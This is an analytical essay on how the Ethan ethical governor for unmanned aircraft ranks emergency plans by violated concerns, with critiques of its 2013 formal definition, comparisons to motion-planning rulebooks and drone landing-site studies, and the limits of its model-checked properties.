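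As a procedure on lists of ranks, the rule has four steps:

1. For each plan, write down the ranks of the concerns it violates, from highest to lowest. Repeat a rank if the plan violates several concerns of that rank.
2. Compare the first number in each list. If they differ, the plan with the lower number is more ethical.
3. If they are equal, move to the next position in both lists and compare again.
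4. If one list ends first, its plan is more ethical. If both end together, the plans are equally ethical.

A plan that violates nothing has an empty list, so it beats any plan that violates something.

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words in the same way. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, define it for lists of equal length. To put plans in that form, let nᵢ(p) be the number of concerns of rank i that plan p violates. Plan p is more ethical than plan q if there is a rank i for which

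nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q), and nₖ(p) = nₖ(q) for every k > i

Counting the violations at each rank gives the same result as comparing the sorted lists. At the highest rank where the counts differ, the list for the plan with fewer violations drops to a lower number or ends, while the other list still has an entry at that rank.

The rule compares every pair of plans consistently, so the agent always has a plan it can choose. Violations that two plans share cancel out, because they add the same amount to both counts.

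### Low fuel and failed brakes

In the low-fuel case, the sorted lists are [4, 3, 2, 1] for the field with power lines, [5, 2] for the field with people and [4, 2] for the empty road. The field with people comes last because its list starts with 5. The other two lists start with 4, for damage to critical infrastructure. The next number is 3 for the field with power lines, where the aircraft could hit objects on the ground, and 2 for the road, so the agent lands on the road.

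The agent never has to consider damage to the aircraft. The 500-foot rule doesn't affect the choice either, because all three landings break it. If a vehicle blocked the road, the agent would choose the power lines over the people, although the power-line landing violates four concerns and the other violates two.

With failed brakes, the lists are [2, 1] for turning left, [3, 1] for turning right and [4] for carrying on. The agent turns left because that list has the lowest first number. The label for carrying on oddly omits damage to the unmanned aircraft, which a collision would almost certainly cause. The omission doesn't affect the choice here, since rank 4 already puts that plan last.

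In the erratic intruder case, if turning left doesn't shake off the intruder, the agent has two other proposals. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, so its list is [4]. An emergency landing has the same risk, but it could also hit objects on the ground and would break the 500-foot rule, so its list is [4, 3, 2]. The agent returns to base because that list ends first.

With more than two plans, the agent can also eliminate them rank by rank. It keeps the plans with the fewest violations at the highest rank, then, of those, the plans with the fewest at the next rank, and stops when one plan is left or the ranks run out. In the low-fuel case, rank 5 eliminates the field with people, rank 4 eliminates nothing, and rank 3 eliminates the field with power lines. Halder and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind, called preemptive optimisation, in which the best result for each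 objective limits the search on the next. They avoid it because the computation grows with the number of objectives. This is a problem for a car searching a vast range of possible paths, but hardly for an agent comparing three plans.

### Adding up ranks or counting breaches

Simpler rules might seem just as reasonable. The agent could add up the ranks and choose the plan with the lowest total, or choose the plan with the fewest concerns.

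| Plan | Ranks violated | Place under the ranked rule | Sum of ranks | Number of concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low fuel** | | | | |
| Empty road | 4, 2 | 1st | 6 | 2 |
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2nd | 10 | 4 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 | 3rd | 7 | 2 |
| **Brake failure** | | | | |
| Turn left | 2, 1 | 1st | 3 | 2 |
| Turn right | 3, 1 | 2nd | 4 | 2 |
| Carry straight on | 4 | 3rd | 4 | 1 |

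Counting does badly in both emergencies. It rates the road and the field with people as equally bad, and when the brakes fail, it picks the plan that sends the unmanned aircraft into the manned one.

Adding up the ranks gives the right first choice in both cases, but the second choices are worse. Without the road, the aircraft would land among people, because that option's total of 7 is lower than the alternative's 10. If the aircraft could not turn left, hitting the airport worker and hitting the manned aircraft would have equal totals, so the method would not favor either.

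The sums also depend on which numbers the designers choose. If they had numbered the collision with people 10 instead of 5, the order of gravity would be the same, but the total for that field would rise to 12 and the power lines would become the second choice. To use sums, designers have to decide how many light breaches add up to a grave one, and ranks don't contain that information. Halder and colleagues similarly complain that weights in motion planning are easy to misread and take great effort to tune, and that the right weights vary a lot between scenarios.

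A weighted sum can still reproduce the ranked rule if each weight is greater than all the lower ones put together. For the low-fuel list, doubling the weight at each rank is enough, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The road then scores 8 + 2 = 10, the power lines 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 and the people 16 + 2 = 18, which is the same order as before. Ethan's concerns are either met or not met, and Halder and colleagues note that engineers can construct weights for objectives of this kind, though equivalent weights do not exist for every lexicographic problem.

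Doubling the weight at each rank fails when two concerns share a rank, as the turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule do in the intruder list. If each rule had weight 1 and hitting an object on the ground had weight 2, breaking both rules would count as much as hitting the object. Weights of 1, 1, 3 and 6 would restore the ranking.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) has a rule that resembles the aircraft's but stops earlier. It compares the highest-priority rules that two trajectories violate. If these have equal priority, it compares scores for how badly each trajectory violates them, and it ignores everything of lower priority. In the low-fuel case, landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines would both damage infrastructure. If the scores recorded only yes or no, the plans would tie, and the objects on the ground and the wrecked aircraft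 would be ignored. If the scores were graded, the choice would depend on which landing did more damage to infrastructure. That is arguably the more important question, but Ethan cannot answer it because its labels do not record the extent of a breach.

### The definition printed in 2013

The formal definition in the 2013 paper doesn't quite express the rule it was meant to. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. According to the definition, p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if at least one of these conditions holds:

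1. S₂ contains a concern whose rank is higher than the rank of every concern in S₂.
2. For some rank i, S₁ contains fewer concerns of rank i than S₂ does, and for each concern in S₁ with a higher rank k, S₂ contains exactly one concern of rank k.

If neither condition holds, the plans are equally ethical.

Condition 1 can never hold as printed, because no concern outranks itself. The second "S₂" is almost certainly a misprint for "S₁". With that correction, the condition applies when p₂ violates a more serious concern than any p₁ violates. The misprint doesn't change any verdict, because condition 2 already covers those cases. If S₂ contains a concern of rank i that outranks everything in S₁, then S₁ has no concerns of rank i or higher, so condition 2 holds.

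The words "exactly one" in condition 2 cause more trouble. They are harmless when every concern has its own rank, as in the line-up and low-fuel lists. They are also harmless in the intruder list, which has two concerns at rank 2 but none below them. They would cause a problem if the designers added damage to the aircraft itself to that list at rank 1, its rank in the other two lists.

A plan that breaks both flight rules has the ranks {2, 2}, and a plan that breaks both and also damages the aircraft has {2, 2, 1}. Under the definition, the two plans are equally ethical, even though the second has every violation of the first plus one more. To prefer {2, 2}, the agent would have to apply condition 2 at rank 1, where {2, 2} has fewer violations. But the condition also requires the other plan to have exactly one concern of rank 2, and {2, 2, 1} has two.

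The wording can also produce a contradiction. Compare {2, 2} with {2, 1}, a plan that breaks one of the rules and damages the aircraft. At rank 2, {2, 1} has fewer violations, so it is more ethical. At rank 1, {2, 2} has fewer violations, and each of its two rank 2 concerns can be matched with exactly one in {2, 1}, because the same concern can be used for both matches. So {2, 2} is also more ethical than {2, 1}, although Dennis and colleagues state that their definition gives a total order over plans.

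They probably meant that each concern in S₁ should have a different partner in S₂. With that change, condition 2 is equivalent to the four-step procedure. If every graver concern in S₁ has its own partner, then S₁ has no more concerns than S₂ at any rank above i, and fewer at rank i. S₁ therefore has fewer concerns at the highest rank where the counts differ, which favours p₁.

It is unclear whether the 2016 article by Dennis and colleagues corrected the definition. Its abstract mentions a framework for ethical plan selection but does not give the order. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher referred readers to the article for the details and repeated only the general aim of minimising the number and gravity of violations.

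The slides for Dennis's 2021 talk, which cite the article, contain a different version. On the slides, a plan is worse than another in any of three cases:

- It violates a concern and the other plan violates none.
- The worst concern that it alone violates is graver than the worst concern that only the other plan violates.
- Those two concerns are equally grave, but it violates more concerns in total.

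This version correctly puts {2, 2, 1} below {2, 2}, but its last case counts all violations, including the light ones. Suppose two plans violate different concerns of rank 3, and the first also violates one concern of rank 2 while the second also violates two of rank 1. The sorted lists are [3, 2] and [3, 1, 1], so the four-step procedure selects the second plan. The slides' rule selects the first because it has two violations instead of three. That rule may only be a simplification for the talk, but anyone who implements the method should choose one version and test it on plans that violate several concerns of equal rank.

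### How finely the principles are divided

The result also depends on what the designers count as a single breach. In Dennis and Fisher's 2024 version of the forced landing, landing in the field with power lines or on the road breaches only "do not damage property", so the two plans tie and the agent may choose either. The 2013 list separates them because it divides property into critical infrastructure and objects on the ground.

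The tie arises because the 2024 labels both merge the two kinds of property and leave out the damage to the aircraft from landing among power lines. If the 2013 list had a single property concern, with the 500-foot rule and damage to the aircraft below it, the road would still be chosen because landing among the power lines also wrecks the aircraft. If the 2024 labels had included that damage, the field with power lines would have breached two principles and the road one, so the road would have been chosen there too.

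Dividing a concern into parts of equal rank can reverse a choice even when the physical situation is the same. Suppose an aircraft with failed brakes has two ways off the runway. On one, it flattens a runway light and a sign but is not damaged. On the other, it flattens only a light but bends its undercarriage. If the policy has one concern for airport hardware, the lists are [2] and [2, 1], and the agent hits the light and the sign. If lights and signs are separate concerns of rank 2, the lists become [2, 2] and [2, 1], and the agent bends its undercarriage.

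Dividing the more serious principles matters more. The line-up list treats hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting a person on foot, but the four general principles don't distinguish between them. If the agent used the four principles at line-up and kept the published labels, turning right would breach the principles about people and about the aircraft itself, while carrying on would breach only the one about people. If it could not turn left, the agent would therefore carry on into the manned aircraft to avoid some damage to itself. Adding the missing damage to the label for carrying on would make the two options tie, so the agent would still have no reason to avoid the manned aircraft.

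The ranked rule does limit these effects. If a collision with a person ranks above property concerns, no number of property concerns that the designers create can outweigh it. Under a rule that adds or counts concerns, ten property concerns could outweigh it.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy worked out which changes to a ranking are safe. A rulebook is a set of prioritized rules, though some pairs of rules may be unranked. Each rule scores how badly a trajectory violates it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule. When every pair of rules is ranked, this is the lexicographic order again.

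They proved that designers preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook when they set the priority between two rules that had none, combine rules of equal rank into one score, or add a rule below all the others. A rule added anywhere else can overturn earlier preferences. Designers could therefore add damage to the aircraft at the bottom of the intruder list without reversing any choice, provided that they used a correct version of the plan order. Adding a concern about people on the ground at the top would change some choices, as intended.

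### Ranked goals in other planners

Dennis and colleagues found two precedents for comparing plans in work on BDI agents, neither of which is about ethics. In Visser, Thangarajah and Harland (2011), the agent counts the desires that each plan satisfies, without ranking the desires. Sardiña and Shapiro (2003) rank the agent's goals, and Dennis and colleagues say this way of selecting plans is much like the aircraft's.

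Two closely related papers on motion planning also appeared in 2013. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* looks for a trajectory that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no trajectory can satisfy all of it. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* arranges safety rules in priority classes and calculates a "level of unsafety" for each trajectory. The chapter on minimum-violation synthesis in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives each rule both a level in a hierarchy and a numerical weight. With such a scheme, designers could make one breach count for more than another of the same rank, which they cannot do in Ethan.

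*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest formal counterpart to the aircraft's rule, though it is intended for robots. In its example, a robot can satisfy only one of two unranked values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". If the robot gives up as few values as possible, killing someone and leaving the door open are equally good solutions. The paper therefore sorts values into levels and uses a lower level only when the higher ones do not decide between the plans.

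At each level, they offer two ways to compare plans. The first prefers the plan that satisfies more values. Since the number of values at a level is fixed, that plan also violates fewer, so this is the aircraft's rule without the faults in the 2013 wording. The second prefers a plan only if it satisfies every value at that level that its rival does, and at least one more.

These methods differ on plans that violate different concerns of equal rank. For example, one manoeuvre might break only the turn-right rule and another only the 500-foot rule. Counting makes them equally good. The other method cannot compare them, because neither set of satisfied values contains the other. Counting suits an agent that must choose something, but it assumes that any two breaches of the same rank are worse than any one, whereas equal rank means only that no single breach is worse than another.

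Grandi and colleagues also include the robot's own goals in the comparison by ranking them among the levels of values. They call this rank the robot's "degree of morality", which is lower the higher the goals rank. They advise designers to restrict the possible ranks so that a goal cannot override safety. Ethan's rule compares only violations, so it cannot break a tie in favor of the plan that serves the mission better. Putting the mission on the lowest level would break such ties without letting the mission outweigh any concern.

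### Duties that begin when another is broken

The lower ranks in a policy somewhat resemble the contrary-to-duty obligations that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm wrote about in 1963. For example, a contrary-to-duty obligation could express the rule that an aircraft that cannot avoid damaging infrastructure should at least avoid hitting other things on the ground.

Dennis and colleagues point out that their ranked principles, by contrast, all apply from the start. This can change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose the aircraft can land in an empty field or in a field with a trailer, and neither field contains any infrastructure. If the duty to avoid objects began only after the aircraft had damaged infrastructure, it would not apply here, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the trailer. Under the ranked policy, hitting the trailer is a breach of rank 3, so the agent lands in the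 empty field.

The resemblance probably arises because the agent considers lower ranks only when the two plans tie on the higher ones. But two plans tie there whether both violate a graver concern or neither does.

Contrary-to-duty obligations can express a duty that arises from a breach, which the ranking cannot express directly. For example, an aircraft that has to land on a road ought to warn the traffic, a duty it would not have if it landed in a field. The designers could approximate this by adding a concern such as "do not land on a road without a warning" at rank 1. A road landing with a warning would then have the list [4, 2] and one without a warning [4, 2, 1], so the agent would give the warning. This works only if the planner proposes both versions and labels them correctly.

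## What the aircraft's agent does when its normal plans fail

In Ethan, the planner supplies both the plans to be compared and the label that each one needs for the comparison. The agent uses the planner only when it has run out of the plans that its programmers wrote, so ordinary flight involves no ethical comparison. In her 2021 slides, Dennis calls this arrangement "ethical reasoning as a fall back". It fits her description of a constraint-based system, in which one part of the software handles ethics and limits what the rest can do. A global system would treat every decision as an ethical one.

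### Ethan's reasoning cycle

Ethan inherits most of its cycle from Gwendolen. Dennis and colleagues changed how the agent selects plans and what it does when it has none left:

1. An event, such as a sensor alert, gives the agent a goal.
2. The agent collects the plans for that goal whose conditions it believes to hold. It picks one and converts it into an intention.
3. It records the plan under the goal, together with the details that matched the plan to the situation.
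4. It carries out the steps and checks its sensors and messages between them.
5. If it has still not achieved the goal, it picks again, leaving out every plan it has already tried for that goal.
6. When no untried plan is left, it sends the planner the goal and the list of concerns that apply in the current flight phase.
7. The planner returns new plans, each with a label. The agent adds them to its library, picks the one that the policy ranks as least unethical, and goes back to step 3.

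A brake failure takes the agent to step 6 before it has tried any plan. All its take-off plans require the belief that all is well, which the agent holds by default unless it believes the brakes have failed. When a sensor check reports the failure, the agent drops that belief and none of the take-off plans applies. The weakness of this default is that if the brakes failed and the sensor reported nothing, the agent would carry on with its ordinary plans and never consult the policy.

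The presumption that ordinary plans are ethical leaves a similar gap. Dennis and Fisher explain that testing or verification is supposed to justify this presumption in advance. The plans carry no labels, so the agent never weighs them against the policy. If an intruder approached head-on while a hang-glider was flying off to the right, the agent would still turn right unless its programmers had written an exception, because it would have a lawful plan and wouldn't yet have contacted the planner.

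Dropping a plan after one failure stops the agent from repeatedly turning right while another aircraft closes in. It also rules out a second right turn, even if the intruder has changed course and the turn might now work. The record of failed plans belongs to the goal, so it seems to lapse once the agent achieves the goal. If the sensor briefly lost the intruder, the agent would conclude that it had avoided the collision, and at the next alert it would try the right turn first again.

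The whole cycle suits manoeuvres that leave the aircraft in the air and able to try something else. A landing usually allows only one attempt, so mislabelling a landing site does more damage than mislabelling a turn.

### The erratic intruder

In the intruder scenario, the detect-and-avoid sensor reports an intruder and the agent adopts the goal of avoiding a collision. Its only plan is the lawful right turn. The agent requests a route to the right, waits for it, instructs the control system to fly it, and pauses for a set time to let the turn take effect. The sensor still reports the intruder, so the plan has failed.

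The agent then sends the planner its goal and the four concerns for emergency avoidance, and receives three proposals.

| Stage | Plans left, with the ranks they violate | Agent's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plans | Turn right (no label) | Turn right | Intruder keeps coming |
| Planner's proposals | Turn left [2]; return to base [4]; emergency landing [4, 3, 2] | Turn left | Intruder matches the turn |
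| Proposals not yet tried | Return to base [4]; emergency landing [4, 3, 2] | Return to base | Collision avoided |

The label on the left turn seems too lenient. It lists only a breach of the turn-right rule and omits a collision with the intruder, which had just failed to move aside for a right turn and went on to follow the left one. After two failed turns, the agent had good evidence that this intruder follows whatever it does, but Ethan has no step for revising labels after a failure. This made no difference here, because both remaining plans already included a collision with an aircraft. If the planner had also proposed a sharper left turn with the label [2], the agent would have tried that before returning to base.

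The agent also ignores how likely a plan is to work. It tries plans in order of the seriousness of the rules they break, starting with the least serious, and each attempt uses up distance. Two aircraft that each fly at 100 knots approach each other at about 100 metres a second, so a ten-second pause to see whether a turn has worked brings them about a kilometre closer. A pilot might skip a mild manoeuvre that will probably fail and go straight to one that breaks a more serious rule but gets the aircraft out of the way.

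### A planner that doesn't know the ranking

In step 6, the agent sends the planner the concerns without their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending the whole policy and having the planner return the single most ethical plan, but decided against it because this would reveal the policy to the planner, which they consider undesirable in some cases. They give no example, but the worry makes sense if the planner belongs to another company, or if a hostile pilot could find out what the aircraft will sacrifice first. Keeping the ranks also means the agent compares the plans itself, so a model checker can examine the comparison.

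The policy is only partly private, because the aircraft's choices reveal some of it. If a planner offers a left turn and a return to base, and the aircraft turns left, the planner can infer that the policy treats breaking the turn-right rule as no worse than risking a collision. Each emergency reveals another such comparison, so an operator with a large fleet would reveal many.

More seriously, a planner without the ranks has no reason to search one bad area instead of another. With them, it could ignore every field with people as soon as it found a site that violated nothing worse than rank 2. Suppose the planner without ranks has time to return only two of the three low-fuel landings and keeps the two that violate the fewest concerns. It would return the road and the field with people, which have two violations each, and drop the field with power lines, which has four. If a lorry then pulled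 onto the road, the agent might have only the field with people left.

Designers could compromise by having the agent send the planner its most serious concerns as prohibitions, then relax them one at a time if the planner finds no plan. This would focus the search, but anyone who saw the sequence of queries could infer the ranking from it.

### Labels that the programmers wrote

For the 2013 experiments, Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in for the planner in each scenario, which returned a fixed list of plans with fixed labels. They were studying how an agent should use a planner's output, and they left the planner itself to existing research on route planning. The programmers supplied the facts that there were people in the field and that a landing could damage the road, and the prototype did not detect or work out either one.

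In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher found that case studies of ethical reasoning by machines either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or relied on an oracle, a source that supplies the right answer. Ronald Arkin's group, for instance, assumed that its weapon system could identify targets accurately and gave the governor the relevant information at the start of each scenario.

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol came closer to computing the evidence. According to Dennis and Fisher, the group's robots simulate their possible actions together with the movements of nearby people and robots, then score each action on criteria that include how close it would let a person come to danger. The simulation relies on simplifying assumptions about where everyone is heading. It can predict harms such as collisions, but it can't establish whether an action infringes somebody's autonomy.

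Dennis and Fisher proposed giving each ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, its own evidence-gathering component, with an "ethical arbiter" using the components' results to choose among the options. The evidence could include how certain and how severe a harm is and how many people it affects. Ethan's labels include none of this. Dennis and Fisher acknowledged that their architecture doesn't itself solve any of the practical problems. In 2021, Dennis still listed situational awareness, which she described as getting the information needed to start ethical reasoning, as an open question.

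Better evidence matters because the 2016 proof by Dennis and colleagues covers only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, and those beliefs include the labels.

### What computing a label would take

Before a planner can label a landing site "collide with people", it must detect the people, perhaps from a height, in poor light or under trees. It must then predict where the aircraft will touch down and stop, which depends on its height, the wind and any damage. Finally, it must decide whether the chance of hitting somebody is high enough to justify the label. That threshold is a choice that sensor data cannot settle, and changing it can change where the aircraft lands.

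If the planner added the concern to every landing with any chance of hitting someone, all three low-fuel landings would violate this rank 5 concern, because a person could be walking beneath the power lines and a car could turn onto the road. Their lists would be [5, 2] for the field with people, [5, 4, 2] for the road and [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] for the field with power lines. All three lists start with 5, so the aircraft would land in the field with people, which has the lowest second number.

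A very high threshold also makes the agent choose the field. If the planner labelled only landings that would probably hit someone, it might not label a landing among a thinly scattered crowd. The list for the field would then be [2], and the agent would land there instead of on the road. The agent lands on the road only if the threshold falls between the chance of hitting someone on the road and the chance of hitting someone in the field.

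The planner also has to finish in time. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, tested a planner on simulated engine failures in a Cessna 182, a light aeroplane, near Washington, D.C. When it considers only the risk to other air traffic, it finds a path to a runway in 2.9 seconds on average on a laptop. A search that guarantees the best path takes minutes, so they accept a worse path to get one in time.

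Their planner has an easier task than Ethan's would. It chooses among a few known airports and assumes that the aircraft can reach at least one and that the wind is steady and known. It estimates the danger to people on the ground from population density, which doesn't show whether a football ground is empty or full.

### Twenty landings in a simulated city

Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, gave part of the planner's job to vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. Their simulated drone is a quadcopter with a downward-facing camera. When an alarm sounds, a small neural network estimates distances from the camera image, and conventional software picks out flat areas large enough to land on. The vision-language model receives up to five cropped pictures of these areas and ranks them from most to least suitable.

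A conventional controller then flies the drone above the top choice, and the model examines a close-up and confirms or cancels the landing. If it confirms, the drone descends part of the way and the model checks again. This repeats until the drone is within five metres, and then it lands. If the model cancels, the whole process starts again. After ten rounds, the drone lands regardless.

Ortiz and colleagues first tested the models on two scenes, each with a clear roof and a cluttered one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the clear roof first every time. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, did so in only 20% of trials in one scene. In the other, it usually cancelled sound landings because it described ordinary roof tiles as uneven. Small models matter because a drone could carry one, whereas the largest models run in remote data centres that an aircraft with a broken radio link couldn't reach.

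For the main test, the researchers placed the drone at 20 points spread across a detailed simulated city with moving cars and pedestrians. GPT-5 chose the landing sites. Fifteen runs ended safely, all on open rooftops, and five did not:

- Two ended on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment, which the model had cleared for landing.
- One ended on a highway with no traffic in view at the time of the decision.
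- One ended on a highway where a vehicle was already present and the alternatives were heavily obstructed.
- One reached the ten-round limit. Late in the run, the model had cancelled a landing on a clear roof because it took pipes for birds, and the drone made a forced landing.

With only 20 runs, a 75% success rate is consistent with a true rate of about 53% to 89%. The researchers also judged which landings were safe themselves. The test is still far more informative than a hard-coded label, because the system had to find the landing sites as well as choose among them.

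Ethan's low-fuel list includes an "empty public road", but a road that is empty when the planner labels it may not be empty at touchdown. In one run, the model picked an empty stretch of highway, then cancelled because a car drove onto it while the drone was on its way. The same thing happened three rounds later. In the fifth round, the model chose the same highway with a vehicle in view because the alternative, a car park, was too cluttered. The road happened to clear as the drone arrived, and the drone landed.

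The models' response times were also a problem, averaging from 3.8 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 25.8 seconds for GPT-5. InternVL 2.5, an open model that ran on a local machine, took 8.6 seconds. Each round requires one response to rank the sites and another to confirm the choice. The safe landings took 2.2 rounds on average, so GPT-5's responses alone would take nearly two minutes. A quadcopter with enough battery can hover for that long, but an aeroplane gliding at a descent rate of 750 feet a minute would lose about 1,400 feet.

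### An order hidden in a prompt

Like Ethan's principles, the instructions that Ortiz and colleagues gave the model contain requirements that it may break when it has no better option. A site must be clear of obstructions, clear of people and flat. The model must always choose a site, and if none is perfectly safe, it must pick the one with the lowest risk. But the prompt doesn't rank the three requirements or define the lowest risk, so the model has to rank them itself in each case.

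An outsider would struggle to reconstruct that order. Ortiz and colleagues write that, in the five-round highway run, the absence of traffic outweighed an explicit instruction to avoid highways, but the prompts printed with the study contain no such instruction. The imaginary birds are just as hard to interpret. The researchers describe the model as protecting the birds, but in its printed explanation the model treats them as a collision hazard. In Ethan's terms, harming animals and damaging the aircraft are separate concerns, and a reader could look up the rank of each.

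For the next version, Ortiz and colleagues suggest penalising cluttered roofs more heavily and marking roads as riskier than benign flat areas. These corrections conflict when a drone must choose between a cluttered roof and a road, as it apparently did in the second highway landing. Strengthening both warnings doesn't establish which one the model should prioritise.

With an explicit list, someone who disagrees with a decision can change one line and work out the consequences. Under Ethan's low-fuel list, landing on a cluttered roof would probably violate ranks 3, 2 and 1, for hitting objects, flying too low and damaging the aircraft. Landing on a road violates ranks 4 and 2, so the agent would choose the roof. The list would not have helped with the birds, because the error there was in the label.

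A formula can also contain an implicit ranking. Tekaslan and Atkins intended their planner to weigh the risk to other aircraft together with the risk to people on the ground. They found that the risk to other aircraft usually dominates because it accumulates over the flight and grows much larger. The risk to people on the ground affects the search only when the risk in the air is negligible. The planner therefore puts air traffic ahead of people on the ground because of the size of the numbers.

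### Site selection in 2026

*A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses landing sites using both images and information a camera can't provide. The system first searches satellite or aerial images for open ground. A vision-language model then inspects each candidate site and ranks those that pass, using map data on nearby schools, petrol stations and power lines, along with the time of day, the weather and local events. A school playground, for example, is a bad choice at ten on a weekday morning but may be acceptable at midnight.

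In a test of the ranking step, the model classified each site in 200 sets of four as suitable, unsuitable or other. It called the best site suitable and the worst unsuitable in 68% of the sets from Potsdam and 67% of those from Nanjing. It made a serious error, rejecting the best site or accepting the worst, in 11% of the Potsdam sets and 8% of the Nanjing sets. Without the map data, these rates rose to 28% and 27%. Much of the model's skill therefore came from information about what a place is used for, which a picture of flat ground may not show.

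Hua and colleagues attribute most of the errors to subtle cues, such as a note that a square was empty at 5 a.m. They report that the error rate falls to 5% when they exclude 80 such cases. But those cases make up 40% of the benchmark, and unusual circumstances are common in emergencies. The images come from existing collections and can't show who is in a field now, so the system would have to learn about a crowd from another source.

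The filtering step illustrates the effect of the threshold for accepting a site. Among the newer models compared, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious. On the Potsdam images, 97% of the sites it accepted were suitable, but it missed about half of the suitable sites. Grok 4.20 found 70% of them, but a quarter of the sites it accepted were unsuitable. Rejecting suitable sites matters little when there are many to choose from, but for an aircraft with three sites in reach, rejecting a good one could leave only bad ones.

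Hua and colleagues treat slow responses as part of the safety problem. They suggest mapping landing risk before the flight, so that the aircraft has less to reason about in an emergency. With Ethan, a planner could attach most labels in advance and use its few seconds in the emergency to check for people and vehicles.

Explicit rules can also produce labels. Qian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing*, built NeuroSymLand, a system that converts camera images into a map of regions and objects, with a probability for each. Written rules then mark regions as hazardous, for example when a paved area contains a person or when water is nearby. A language model drafts the rules before the flight, and engineers review them and ask for corrections. The rules include the probability threshold for a hazard,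 so a regulator could read it and object. The system found a safe site in 61 of 72 simulated scenarios, while four other methods found one in between 37 and 57.

NeuroSymLand, however, uses its rules as a veto. It gives every hazardous region a score of zero and ranks only the others, so it cannot choose when every region is hazardous, like a purely prohibitive governor. Qian and colleagues also record which rules marked each region as hazardous, and that record is close to the label Ethan needs. If designers assigned each hazard rule a rank, the agent could compare the regions that the veto rejects. The present rules treat a person in the landing zone and a nearby tree alike, so the designers would have to decide whether the person is worse.

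## What the model checker proves about the choice

At the end of the 2013 paper, Dennis and colleagues claim to have proved that their prototype acts unethically only when every other option is worse. The proof consists of four properties that AJPF checked on the program for the erratic intruder. These properties are weaker than the claim, because an agent could satisfy all of them and still make an emergency landing when the policy requires it to return to base.

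### Storing the choice as beliefs

AJPF checks statements about what an agent believes over time. In 2013 its property language had no terms for ethics, so Dennis and colleagues changed Ethan to store more beliefs as it runs. The agent records which plans apply to its goal, which it has tried, and which concerns each plan violates. When it selects a plan, it also stores the belief concern(φ) for each concern φ that the plan violates.

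The researchers then added rules that let the agent derive further beliefs from these:

- A plan is untried if it applies and the agent has not yet tried it.
- An untried plan escapes a list L of concerns if it violates nothing in L.
- The belief others_violate(L) holds if no untried plan escapes L.

The agent applies the last rule by searching for an untried plan that violates nothing in L. If it finds none, or has no untried plans left, it concludes that all the other plans violate something in L.

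Dennis and colleagues call this work preliminary. They would rather not add beliefs to the program only for the proof, because such beliefs could affect how the program runs. A richer property language would have avoided the need for them, but it was beyond the scope of the research.

### The four properties

For the intruder case, let φ₁ be a breach of the turn-right rule, φ₂ a breach of the 500-foot rule, φ₃ a collision with objects on the ground and φ₄ a collision with an aircraft. Their ranks are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The property for φ₄ is

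□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

In words, whenever the agent believes that its selected plan risks hitting an aircraft, it also believes that every untried plan risks hitting one. The other three properties have the same form, with longer lists for the lighter concerns:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

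In the simulated environment, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any manoeuvre could succeed or fail. AJPF checked every resulting run and found that the four properties held. For each property, it explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a 3.06 GHz iMac. The model was this small because the planner always returned the same three plans with the same labels.

### Wrong choices that would pass

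Of those three plans, turning left violates φ₁, returning to base violates φ₄, and making an emergency landing violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄. Once the ordinary right turn has failed, an agent could try them in six orders. Only one of these follows the policy, but two satisfy the properties.

| Order in which the agent tries the plans | Properties that fail |
|---|---|
| Left, base, landing (the policy's order) | None |
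| Left, landing, base | None |
| Base, left, landing | φ₄ |
| Base, landing, left | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ |
| Landing, left, base | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ |
| Landing, base, left | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ |

In the second row, the agent makes the emergency landing even though it could still return to base. The properties still hold despite this mistake because φ₄ is on every list. Returning to base violates φ₄, which is enough to satisfy the properties for all three of the landing's concerns.

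The φ₄ property alone rejects the other four wrong orders. The φ₁ property cannot reject any order, because its list contains every concern and all three plans violate something. It could reject only an agent that broke the turn-right rule while a plan with no violations, such as the ordinary right turn, was still untried.

For the program that AJPF checked, the φ₂ and φ₃ properties hold only because no untried plan remains when the agent tries the emergency landing. The landing is the only plan that violates either concern, and a correct agent tries it last, so others_violate then holds for any list. Checking these two properties could reveal an agent that landed too early, as the table shows, but the fact that they hold here is not evidence that the agent compared anything.

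The φ₂ property is also slightly too strict. The two flight rules have equal rank, yet φ₁ is missing from the φ₂ list. If the planner offered one manoeuvre that broke only the turn-right rule and another that broke only the 500-foot rule, the policy would let the agent start with either. But the checker would report a fault if the agent started with the second.

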